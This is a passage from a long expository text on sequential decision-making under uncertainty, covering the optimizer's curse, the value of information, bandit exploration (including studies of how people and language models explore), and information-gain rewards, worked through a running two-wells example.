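Someone who places small bets on football matches is close to this case, since the results come out whether or not they bet. In the wells example, a neighbour might draw from B every day and report the result each evening. The stepwise maximiser draws from A on the first day because A's 6 beats B's expected 5. That evening it learns whether B is full, and it uses the better well for the other two days. Its total is 26 if B is full and 18 if B is dry, an average of 22. Drawing from B on the first day would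 average 21.

When B is full, this agent finishes knowing that its first step was worth 4 less than it could have been, even though no available policy was better. At the original wells, the stepwise maximiser loses 3 because the agent learns about B only if it draws from it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If well A gave 8 instead of 6 and there were no neighbour, drawing from B would still be the only way to learn what B gives. But trying B first would give 5 + 9 + 9 = 23 on average, while staying at A would give 24. The stepwise maximiser would be right to stay at A, because trying B would lose more on the first draw, on average, than the information would gain later.

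### Splitting the hindsight gap

At the original wells, the best available policy's average of 21 divides the stepwise maximiser's hindsight gap into two parts:

$$24 - 18 = (24 - 21) + (21 - 18) = 3 + 3$$

The first 3 comes from starting out ignorant. Half the time B turns out to be dry, and the agent has wasted a draw that would have brought 6 from A. No policy can recover this loss, but better planning would recover the second 3. With the neighbour's reports, the stepwise maximiser's gap is 24 − 22 = 2, all of it due to ignorance.

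Guha makes the same distinction in a related problem, where an agent has a limited number of trials and then makes one final choice, which alone earns a reward. For example, there might be 10,000 options, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing, and the agent can test 100 of them. With full information it would average about 0.632, because sometimes no option is worth 1. The best policy averages about 0.010, and a policy that tests only one option averages about 0.0002. Their shortfalls against full information are 0.622 and 0.632, which are almost the same even though the best policy earns about fifty times as much. Guha therefore judges policies against the best that can be achieved with the same limit on trials.

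Full information can also be worth much more than stopping now, even when the agent can gain almost nothing by searching further. In another of Guha's examples, the agent has one option known to be worth 0.6 and 10,000 untested ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 1. It has 1,000 trials left but can change options only ten times. Full information would be worth nearly 0.4 more than stopping now, because at least one untested option is almost certainly worth 1. Ten changes would add at most 0.004 on average, so the agent can be right to stop looking even when it is almost certain that a better option exists.

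### When the scores are only estimates

So far, each score has been a true conditional expectation, but many real scores are rough estimates, such as the average of a few trials or the output of a consultant's model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

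Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate gets 0.85 less than it expected, on average. This average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one is easier to identify. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler first published 0.22 for this case, and raised it in a 2007 correction after a reader pointed out an error in their figures.

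Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate of option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the one that is really best. Then

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - \mu_m \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu_m$ is the highest true value, and the second because $V_k$ is the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages 0 because the estimate of $m$ is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages 0 or more.

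These disappointments add up over a series of steps. If an agent chooses among three equally good options ten times, with fresh errors each time, its running total will overstate its rewards by about 8.5 on average. The options were equally good, so none of the ten choices was a mistake, even though later knowledge systematically lowers their scores in a way that looks like what Goertzel feared. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise writes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the forecast is too optimistic but the decisions themselves may be fine.

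The curse is consistent with the law of iterated expectations, although it seemed to one puzzled reader of Gelman's post to violate it, because a raw estimate is not a conditional expectation. An unbiased estimate satisfies $E[V_i \mid \mu] = \mu_i$, so it would average out to the true value if someone repeated the measurement many times with that value fixed. A posterior mean $\hat v_i$ satisfies $E[\mu_i \mid V] = \hat v_i$, so it is the average true value given the estimates the agent has seen. Because the agent sees those estimates before it chooses, only the second property still holds for the option it chooses.

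Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence. The agent starts with a prior distribution over the true values, describes how accurate the estimates are, applies Bayes's rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means. When everything is normally distributed, there is a simple formula, which Liang's notes also give. If the prior has mean $m_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error has variance $\sigma^2$, then

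$$\hat v_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, m_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, V_i$$

If $m_0$ is 0 and both variances are 1, the formula halves every estimate. The highest of three raw estimates then averages about 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average, which matches the halved estimate. If the agent knows that all the options are equally good, $\tau^2$ is 0 and the formula gives the estimates no weight.

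*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, proves the general result in one line. The agent's choice $k$ depends only on the estimates $V$, so

$$E[\mu_k - \hat v_k] = E\big[E[\mu_k \mid V] - \hat v_k\big] = 0$$

This is the law of iterated expectations again. The same post proves that choosing by posterior means does at least as well on average as choosing by raw estimates.

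When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can change the choice. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about this remedy, describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine have random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60, though all nine boxes contain 45 coins. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the errors alone would produce about 67, so nearly all the variation is noise. Using the formula with a prior fitted to these labels lowers the 60 to about 49, which makes the box marked 50 the best choice. An agent that went by the raw labels would have lost 5 coins through an avoidable mistake.

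The guarantee holds only if the prior matches how true values arise. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people's priors tend to be too wide, which leaves some of the bias in place. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) includes a proof that the ordinary posterior needs no further adjustment when selection acts on the true values and the data together, but it also emphasises that the prior must be well calibrated.

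A planner can suffer more from the curse than a stepwise maximiser, because it uses the highest estimate at one step to calculate values for the step before. Q-learning, an AI training method, does this when it updates an action's value using the highest estimated value in the next state. Even if all the current estimates are unbiased, the updated one will be too high on average. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to score it.

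### An equation that looks both ways

Goertzel proposed to handle re-scoring by changing the Bellman equation itself. With the sums over states written as an expectation, the modified equation is

$$f_t(s_t) = \max_{x_t} E\big[\,p_t + \alpha f_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) + \alpha f_{t-1}(s_{t-1}) \,\big|\, s_t, x_t\,\big]$$

The first two terms, the immediate reward and the value of the next state, make up the ordinary equation with a discount factor $\alpha$. The third term is new. It averages the values of the states at the previous stage that could have led to the present one, weighting each by the probability that it did. Each of these states now refers to a store of knowledge that includes what the agent learned by choosing $x_t$. The term is meant to make an action's value depend partly on how it changes the agent's view of the past.

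Backward induction needs a last stage whose value depends on no other stage. In Goertzel's version, $f_n$ depends on $f_{n-1}$, which depends on both $f_n$ and $f_{n-2}$, and so on back to $f_1$, which refers to a stage before the first. The calculation has no stage to start from, so the agent would have to solve for all the values at once. The backward probabilities are also circular, because which state probably came before depends on how the agent was choosing then, which is part of what the equation is supposed to determine.

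Even when a solution exists, it may not be meaningful. For example, suppose there are two stages, each with one possible action and a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and the missing stages at either end counted as 0, the equation gives $f_1 = 1 + 0.9 f_2$ and $f_2 = 1 + 0.9 f_1$. Both values are therefore 10, although the discounted total is only 1.9. With three such stages, the only solution has three negative values. The equation counts the same rewards repeatedly, because $f_{t-1}$ already includes everything from stage $t$ onwards.

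Suppose we repair the last term by replacing $f_{t-1}$ with the past rewards alone, re-scored with the agent's new knowledge. The repaired term has no effect on what an agent does if it updates its beliefs by conditioning and keeps one standard of reward. Imagine a doctor who has given one patient a new drug and hasn't yet seen the result. The drug is equally likely to be worth 10 to everyone who takes it or 0 to everyone, so the doctor scores that step at 5. Giving the drug to a second patient and watching what happens would move the first patient's score to 10 or 0, while giving the second patient a standard drug would leave it at 5. The first patient's expected score is 5 either way. By the law of iterated expectations, the repaired term adds the same expected amount to every action, so it can't change which action is best.

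Goertzel also suggests modelling small departures from the ordinary framework as random variation around it. That suits this kind of agent well, because re-scoring changes each total by an amount that averages zero.

### Scoring complete histories

The standard way to plan for a retrospective total is to pay the agent nothing until the end and then pay it $F$, calculated from the complete history of its actions and observations. If $h$ is a history so far, and $hxo$ is the same history followed by action $x$ and observation $o$, the best expected payment is

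$$W(h) = \max_x \sum_o P(o \mid h, x)\, W(hxo)$$

with $W(h) = F(h)$ for a complete history. This equation has an end to start from. Everitt and colleagues define the value of a policy by a similar recursion over histories, for an agent with a fixed, finite lifetime.

The drawback is the number of histories. With two slot machines that pay 1 or nothing, each pull has four possible combinations of machine and result, so there are $4^{100}$ histories of 100 pulls, or about $10^{60}$. Most of the differences between them don't matter for the future, because the agent's beliefs depend only on how many wins and losses each machine has had. There are just 176,851 possible sets of these counts after 100 pulls.

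Planning over these *belief states* instead of whole histories needs a further argument, because two histories can lead to the same beliefs with different rewards already earned. By the identity of the three totals, every policy has the same expected total whether the agent receives each step's expected reward as it takes that step or receives $F$ at the end. The planner can therefore use the ordinary Bellman equation, with its beliefs as part of the state.

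At the wells, the agent thinks that the chance of B being full is 1/2, 1 or 0. With $k$ steps left, certainty that B is full is worth $10k$ and certainty that it is dry is worth $6k$. If the agent doesn't know, the value of its position is

$$f_k = \max\{\,6 + f_{k-1},\; 5 + 8(k-1)\,\}$$

The first option is to draw from A and learn nothing about B, and the second is to try B and then use the better well. Starting from $f_1 = 6$, we get $f_2 = \max\{12, 13\} = 13$ and $f_3 = \max\{19, 21\} = 21$, so the agent should try B at once.

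Belief states greatly reduce the computation, but often not enough. With ten slot machines instead of two, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible combinations of counts after 100 pulls. For the problem of limited trials followed by one choice, Guha notes that this kind of calculation grows exponentially in general, and that no known exact method has a running time that stays manageable as options are added. Guha gives one efficient algorithm that guarantees about 43% of the best achievable value in every case, and another whose guarantee approaches 63% under certain conditions.

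Giving the whole retrospective total as a reward at the end creates a different problem for a stepwise maximiser. Every action before the last step now has an immediate reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. It can see what its choice will bring only at the last step. If it breaks ties at the wells by tossing a coin, it draws from a random well on the first two steps and from the better-looking one on the third, for an average of 18.5. That is slightly more than the 18 it gets from ordinary step rewards, because it sometimes chooses B at random.

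## When does choosing the best next step leave an agent knowing too little?

At the two wells, the stepwise maximiser averages 3 less than the planner because it never learns what B gives. Whether this ignorance matters depends on the value of the missing information.

The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation raises the expected result of the choices that follow it. If an agent is about to draw once, learning beforehand whether B is full raises its expected result from 6 to 8, so that information is worth 2.

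### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Let $U(a)$ be the reward from action $a$, and let $e$ range over the possible results of an observation. By the law of iterated expectations, the value of acting at once is

$$\max_a E[U(a)] = \max_a \sum_e P(e)\, E[U(a) \mid e]$$

An agent that observes first can pick a different action for each result, so the expected value of its decision is

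$$\sum_e P(e)\, \max_a E[U(a) \mid e]$$

For every result $e$, the best action given $e$ does at least as well as the action that is best without the observation, so the second quantity can't be smaller than the first. The two are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the formulas differ only in the order of averaging and picking the maximum.

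Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this before Good, in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The proof assumes that observing carries no penalty and doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to condition on what it sees and then choose the best action. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz rejects the unqualified conclusion and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Some ways of handling uncertainty lead agents to give up reward to avoid information, but a planner that conditions and maximises expected reward never has to.

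### What the stepwise maximiser gives up

Drawing from B is not a free observation. It brings 5 instead of 6 on average, so it costs 1, and it then adds 2 to the expected reward of every later step. Over $T$ steps, the gain from trying B first is

$$2(T-1) - 1 = 2T - 3$$

With one step, the gain from leaving A is −1, so the stepwise maximiser is right to stay. With two steps it loses 1 by staying, with three it loses 3, and with a hundred it loses 197. The loss grows without limit because the agent never learns anything that would change its choice.

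A stepwise maximiser can refuse useful information even when it is very cheap. Suppose an extra step before three draws lets the agent pay a fee to learn whether B is full. A stepwise maximiser would average 24 with this information and 18 without it, but it would refuse to pay even 0.01, because the fee is the only reward or cost in that step. A planner would pay up to 3, since it can average 21 without the information.

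Judging each step by an agent's final knowledge reveals mistakes only in the better policy. If the stepwise maximiser reviews its hundred draws from A one by one, it finds that it chose the better-looking well every time. The planner finds a mistake whenever B turns out to be dry.

This problem is the reverse of the one Goertzel feared. The agent ends up knowing too little to overturn any of its earlier calculations, and it can see the loss only by comparing the total rewards of whole policies, $6T$ against $8T - 3$.

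### Regret, and giving up too soon

Researchers who study bandit problems usually measure performance by *regret*, the cumulative shortfall against always taking the action that is actually best. The stepwise maximiser's regret is 4 per step when B is full and 0 when it is dry, which averages to a total of $2T$ over $T$ steps. Trying B first has an average total regret of 3, however many steps follow. By this measure, an agent fails if its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, because its average loss per step never shrinks, and succeeds if its regret grows more slowly.

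By that standard, even a perfect planner can fail if it discounts the future. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on its price and learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that a shop following the best possible policy may settle on the worse of two prices forever.

The *Gittins index*, which John Gittins developed in the 1970s, can be used to work out when this happens. Suppose the steps go on for ever and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\delta$, where $\delta$ is below 1. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward for ever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the guaranteed reward later. Gittins proved that the best policy is always to pick the arm with the highest index, provided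 that pulling one arm doesn't change the others.

For well B, a sure payment of $\lambda$ per step is worth $\lambda/(1-\delta)$ in total. Trying B brings 5 on average, followed by 10 per step if B is full and $\lambda$ per step if it is dry. The index therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\delta} = 5 + \delta\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{1-\delta} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\delta}\right)$$

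which gives $\lambda = 10/(2-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.9$, B's index is about 9.1. A's index is just 6, so the agent should try B, and it should do so even if A gave 9. When $\delta$ is less than 1/3, B's index falls below 6, and the best policy is to stay at A for ever without finding out.

Noise can lead a much more patient agent to the same end. Suppose a standard drug cures half of all patients, and a new one cures either three quarters or one quarter, with equal chances. With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$, the best policy is to give the new drug until failures outnumber cures by two, and then to use the standard drug for good. If the new drug is better, a doctor who plans this way still has a 1 in 9 chance of abandoning it after early bad luck. A stepwise maximiser that tries the new drug first, when the two look equally good, gives up once failures lead by one, so its chance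 of abandoning a better drug is 1 in 3. Neither doctor returns to the new drug, because patients on the standard drug reveal nothing about it. But only the stepwise maximiser is making a mistake, since the planner stops when further tests would lower its expected discounted reward.

### When stepwise choice learns enough anyway

In some bandit problems, choosing the best next step is also the best long-run policy. Suppose one of two drugs cures three quarters of patients and the other cures one quarter, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. A cure with one drug is as strong evidence as a failure with the other. Both choices are equally informative, so the doctor can give whichever drug looks better. Dorian Feldman proved in 1962 that this is the best policy for any two cure rates, even when one drug is more informative to test.

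Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram extended the idea in 1992 to any number of independent arms, where each arm is one of the same two types. They showed that an arm's Gittins index rises with the probability that it is the better type. The arm with the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest index, whatever the discount factor. The result doesn't apply to the wells, because A always gives 6 and so is neither a full well nor a dry one.

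Changing circumstances can also lead a stepwise maximiser to explore. Suppose well A gives 4 on hot days and 8 on cool ones, with equal chances, and the agent knows the day's temperature before it draws. A still gives 6 on average. On the first hot day, B's expected reward of 5 is higher than A's 4, so the stepwise maximiser draws from B for the immediate reward and learns what B gives. Its average regret is never more than 3, no matter how many days follow.

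In 2021, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi proved a more general result of this kind for *contextual bandits*, in which the agent sees some features of each case before choosing. If rewards depend linearly on the features and the features vary enough, the greedy rule can keep regret close to the lowest possible. For example, a doctor whose patients differ widely will find that each drug looks best for some of them, and so will learn about both drugs without deliberately experimenting.

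### An exact condition

These results each cover one kind of problem. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a condition that determines whether a greedy agent is left knowing too little in any bandit problem with a finite list of possible reward functions. Each function $f$ gives the average reward $f(a)$ of every option $a$. The agent knows the list but not which function, $f^*$, is the true one, and the rewards it sees vary randomly around their averages. The paper's greedy rule starts with some warm-up data. At each step it finds the function that best fits all the data so far, then takes the option with the highest average reward under that function.

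Their condition is *self-identifiability*. It holds if, for every option $a$ that is not truly the best, knowing the average reward of $a$ is enough to show that some other option is better. More exactly, every function $f$ on the list with $f(a) = f^*(a)$ must give some other option a higher average reward than $a$.

If the condition fails, the list contains a *decoy*. This is a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best option, $a_{\text{dec}}$, is not truly the best but gives exactly the average reward that the decoy predicts:

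$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the option that is truly best. At the wells, when B is full, the possibility that B is dry is a decoy. It makes A the best choice and correctly predicts that A will give 6, so drawing from A can never refute it. When B is dry there is no decoy, because anyone who keeps drawing from B sees that it gives nothing.

The condition is sufficient because the greedy rule cannot keep choosing a worse option for long. Each try gives it more data on that option's average reward. The list of possible functions is finite, so after enough tries only those with the correct value for that option still fit the data well. By self-identifiability, each of those functions gives some other option a higher value, so the rule switches. Slivkins and colleagues prove that regret then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number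 of steps.

The proof that the condition is also necessary starts with an agent that has one warm-up sample of each option. There is some chance that the samples of the other options look the way the decoy predicts, and that the average reward from the option that is best under the decoy always stays close to its true value. If both happen, the decoy is always the best fit, and the agent takes the wrong option at every step after the warm-up. Because this has a positive probability, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. That probability may be very small, however, so an agent could run for a long time before the expected loss became noticeable.

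An agent that always chooses the best next step can still learn enough. For example, it may have two options whose average rewards add up to a known number, such as 1. If it keeps getting 0.4 from one, it can infer that the other gives 0.6.

Most problems in which the reward is a sum of separate effects fall on the other side. For example, a grower might be able to set water and fertiliser each to high or low. In truth, high water adds 0.6 and low water subtracts 0.6, while high fertiliser adds 0.2 and low subtracts 0.2. In a decoy, high water adds only 0.2 and high fertiliser subtracts 0.2.

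| Water, fertiliser | True average reward | Decoy's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.8 | 0 |
| High, low | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low, high | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Low, low | −0.8 | 0 |

If a grower comes to believe the decoy, they use high water and low fertiliser every season, get the 0.4 they expect, and never discover the combination that would double it. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems of this kind have a decoy, and so do almost all problems where the only assumption is that similar options have similar rewards. When the agent sees the features of each case before choosing, taking the best next step works well in linear problems if the features vary enough, consistent with Bastani and colleagues' result, but can fail if they don't.

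The greedy rule succeeds under self-identifiability, but so does any other method that avoids options the data have already shown to be worse.

### Looking one test ahead

An agent could solve the two-well problem by checking, before each step, whether one more observation would improve its next decision. This check fails when observations are useful only in combination.

Suppose two fair coins are hidden, and an agent wins 10 if it correctly guesses whether they show the same face. Before guessing, it can look at either or both coins for a fee of 1 each. If it guesses without looking, it wins 5 on average. If it looks at only one coin, the other is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so its chance of winning is still one half and its expected total falls to 4. If it looks at both, it is certain to win and finishes with 10 − 2 = 8. An agent that plans only one look ahead compares 4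 with 5 and guesses without looking. If it had already seen one coin, it would pay to see the other, because that would raise its expected winnings by 5.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz studied a smoother version of this problem in 1984. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the very first bit of information has no value at the margin, so the value of information cannot have diminishing returns throughout. A faulty test of well B shows a similar pattern. Suppose the agent will draw only once, and the test gives the right answer with probability $q$, whichever kind of well B is. After a favourable result, B's expected reward is $10q$, which beats A's 6 only if $q$ is above 0.6. Up to that point the test is worthless, because no result would change the agent's choice. At $q = 0.8$ it is worth 1, and at $q = 1$ it is worth 2. If every small improvement in accuracy costs something,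 an agent that weighs the improvements one at a time will never buy the first. (Their conditions exclude some ties. If A gave 5, even a slightly accurate test would have some value in proportion to its accuracy.)

The same thing can happen in an ordinary bandit problem. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) examines the *knowledge gradient*, a rule that adds to each action's immediate reward the improvement that one observation of it would bring to all the remaining steps. The paper applies the rule to a choice like the one between the standard drug and the new one. If the new drug has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being the better one, a single cure raises that chance to at most 1 in 2. Its expected cure rate is then no higher than the standard drug's, so one result can't change the doctor's choice. The rule therefore gives testing no value, and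 the doctor never tries the new drug, even with an unlimited number of patients to come. When the chance is exactly 1 in 4, the discounting planner described earlier would test the new drug, and never testing it loses about 62 cures per thousand patients on average, compared with knowing which drug is better.

Groups can also get stuck this way. *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) models a series of short-lived agents who each choose one source of information and pass on what they learn. When the best sources are useful mainly in combination, the group can end up in a "learning trap", consulting inferior sources indefinitely.

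### How people and language models explore

Experiments can separate collecting useful evidence from drawing the right conclusion from it, two skills that a bandit problem mixes together. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had 46 people play 100 games each. Each game had four buttons, one that lit up red 90% of the time and three that did so 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, and then had to name the one that favoured red.

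People succeeded about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the best possible policy and 25% for guessing. The best language models did about as well as people overall, but every model the researchers tested lost more than people did by choosing buttons poorly. Letting models reason at length reduced their losses from faulty conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. Pressing buttons earned nothing, so the experiment measures how well people look for evidence when they don't have to give up reward to get it, but not whether they would give up reward for it.

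Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested that trade-off in language models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model a set of 64 bandit problems, each with 50 steps, and told the models to maximise their total reward. With ten buttons and room to reason step by step, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps and stayed with the best they had found.

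When one button appeared many times in its record of past steps, the smallest model also tended to repeat it, choosing that button 96% of the time whatever reward it had brought. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, and its errors look much more like those of a stepwise maximiser. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to work through a standard bandit algorithm, which adds a bonus to each button's estimated reward to reflect how uncertain the estimate is. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm, which suggests that its main weakness was gathering information, not using it.

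Trying every option is sometimes a mistake, though. With twenty buttons and only 50 steps, the two larger models had lower regret than the algorithm, because the algorithm explored so much that too few steps remained to use what it had learned.

Larger models also explore too little. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a tree of hidden rewards, in which some branches started well and then levelled off while others started badly and rose much higher. Each model's score was the best single reward it found. With 36 queries, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 75%. A program of a few lines that chose branches at random, favouring promising ones, reached 94%. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% and the program 97%.

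Splitting a fixed number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that on these tasks such a split can never beat the best possible single run, so the improvement suggests that the models had been settling on a branch too early.

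## Does it help to make information itself the reward?

The stepwise maximiser at the wells never tries B because its reward counts only water. An obvious fix is to reward each step for what it teaches, and Goertzel builds this into the scheme for OpenCog's algorithms. There, the system looks for inputs that make some function large, and each step's immediate reward is the amount of new information it gives about where those inputs are. When the system draws logical conclusions, it can score each one by the information it adds to the premises and background knowledge. Goertzel notes that these scores add up as required "if the knowledge base is assumed constant throughout the inference". That condition is awkward because a step that teaches the agent something changes what it knows.

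### Measuring what a step teaches

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an agent is. If the agent gives probability $p(\theta)$ to each possibility $\theta$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \log_2 p(\theta)$$

A certain belief has an entropy of 0 bits, a belief split evenly between two possibilities has 1 bit, and one split 80:20 has about 0.72 bits. Before anyone draws from well B, the agent's uncertainty about it is 1 bit.

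*Relative entropy* measures how far beliefs have moved. If they go from $p$ to $p'$, it is

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_\theta p'(\theta)\, \log_2 \frac{p'(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$$

Relative entropy is 0 if the agent's beliefs haven't changed and positive otherwise. A move from even odds to 80:20 comes to $0.8 \log_2 1.6 + 0.2 \log_2 0.4$, or about 0.28 bits. Relative entropy can be large even when the agent is no less uncertain than before. If a belief flips from 80:20 to 20:80, its entropy stays the same, but the relative entropy is 1.2 bits.

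*Mutual information* is what an agent expects to learn about an unknown $\Theta$ from an observation $O$ it has not yet made. It is the average relative entropy over the possible results, and it also equals the average fall in entropy:

$$I(\Theta; O) = \sum_o P(o)\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, p\big) = H(\Theta) - \sum_o P(o)\, H(\Theta \mid o)$$

A draw from B has a mutual information of 1 bit with B's true nature, and a draw from A has none.

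### Gains that add up only on average

Suppose the agent makes two observations, $o_1$ and then $o_2$. For any possibility $\theta$,

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o_1, o_2)}{p(\theta)} = \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o_1)}{p(\theta)} + \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o_1, o_2)}{p(\theta \mid o_1)}$$

because $p(\theta \mid o_1)$ cancels. Averaging both sides over all the possibilities and results, weighted by the agent's starting probabilities, gives the *chain rule*:

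$$I(\Theta; O_1, O_2) = I(\Theta; O_1) + I(\Theta; O_2 \mid O_1)$$

The last term is the expected gain from the second observation once the agent knows the first. The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the steps' expected gains sum to the expected total gain.

In a single run, the rewards for each step need not add up to the information gained overall. Suppose an agent starts with a 50:50 belief about a yes-or-no question and has a test that is right 80% of the time. A "yes" moves its belief to 80:20, which earns 0.28 bits. If a second, independent test then says "no", the belief returns to 50:50, which earns another 0.32 bits. The agent has collected 0.60 bits of reward, but its belief is the same as at the start.

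| Two results | Chance | Sum of step gains (bits) | Gain from start to end (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 68% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| They disagree | 32% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The sums go wrong because relative entropy weights each step by the beliefs the agent has just reached, which then change. If the agent re-scores its first step with its final, even beliefs, the step is worth $0.5 \log_2 1.6 + 0.5 \log_2 0.4$, or −0.32 bits, and the two steps correctly sum to 0. Goertzel worried about this re-scoring, which here turns the first step's gain into a loss. The retrospective total is what the agent has actually gained, while the running total, which scores each step as its result comes in, can be too high or too low. On average the two agree, as they did at the wells.

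Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) make the same point in *Planning to Be Surprised*, writing that information gains are "additive only in expectation" for agents that explore an unknown environment. In one simulation, an agent learned the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of its gains at each step rose steadily, while the distance between its current and initial beliefs rose and fell, and the difference between the two figures became large.

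Using the fall in entropy as the reward avoids this, because the intermediate entropies cancel when the rewards are summed, like the potentials in reward shaping. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) defines information gain this way. The two tests would then give rewards of 0.28 and −0.28 bits. But the agent loses reward whenever good evidence makes it less sure.

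Goertzel's condition is stricter than necessary. The chain rule requires one set of starting probabilities, but it allows the agent to update them by conditioning. The chain rule fails if the agent learns something those probabilities did not cover. Suppose an agent concludes that a shop is closed and that its lights are off, and earns 1 bit for each because it treats the two facts as independent. If it then learns a rule that the lights are off exactly when the shop is closed, the two conclusions together were worth only 1 bit.

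### Planning for what a whole path teaches

Since expected gains add up, a planner can use them in place of ordinary rewards in the Bellman equation. Sun and colleagues do this and prove that the resulting policy maximises the expected total gain over any fixed number of steps. The computation grows exponentially, as it does for any planner that works through complete histories.

Practical systems therefore use approximations. Many AI agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan over short imagined paths. To estimate how much a step would teach them, they train several models on the same experience and measure how much the models' predictions disagree. If an agent scores each step of a path separately, it can get full credit for every visit to a corridor where the models disagree, although the later visits would teach it little.

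*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to correct this. To compute a step's reward, it takes the models' disagreement at that step, subtracts the part that earlier steps in the path already explain, adds a noise term, and takes the logarithm of the result. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1, and the noise term is 0.1. If the models disagree about unrelated things at the two steps, the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 both times. If they disagree in exactly the same way, it drops to about 0.19 at the second step.

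The researchers compared seven methods on twelve simulated tasks with no outside reward, and theirs was the only one in the top group on every task. In one maze, it completed roughly ten times as many episodes as a method that used the same models but scored steps separately. In another maze, a method that rewards visiting varied states did about twice as well as theirs. These results measure how widely an agent explores, so they don't show whether it would earn more reward.

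### When is the most informative next step nearly the best?

A simpler approach is to choose the observation with the highest expected immediate gain. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses this rule to decide which fact about a case to look up next, and reports good results on many real data sets. But the rule can fail completely, as it does with the two hidden coins, because seeing just one coin gives no information about whether they match.

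Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition that excludes such cases. It extends diminishing returns to choices that reveal something. Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the worth that item $e$ is expected to add, given the observations $\psi$ so far. The worth is *adaptive submodular* if

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more, and $e$ is still unused. In other words, further observations never raise an item's expected contribution.

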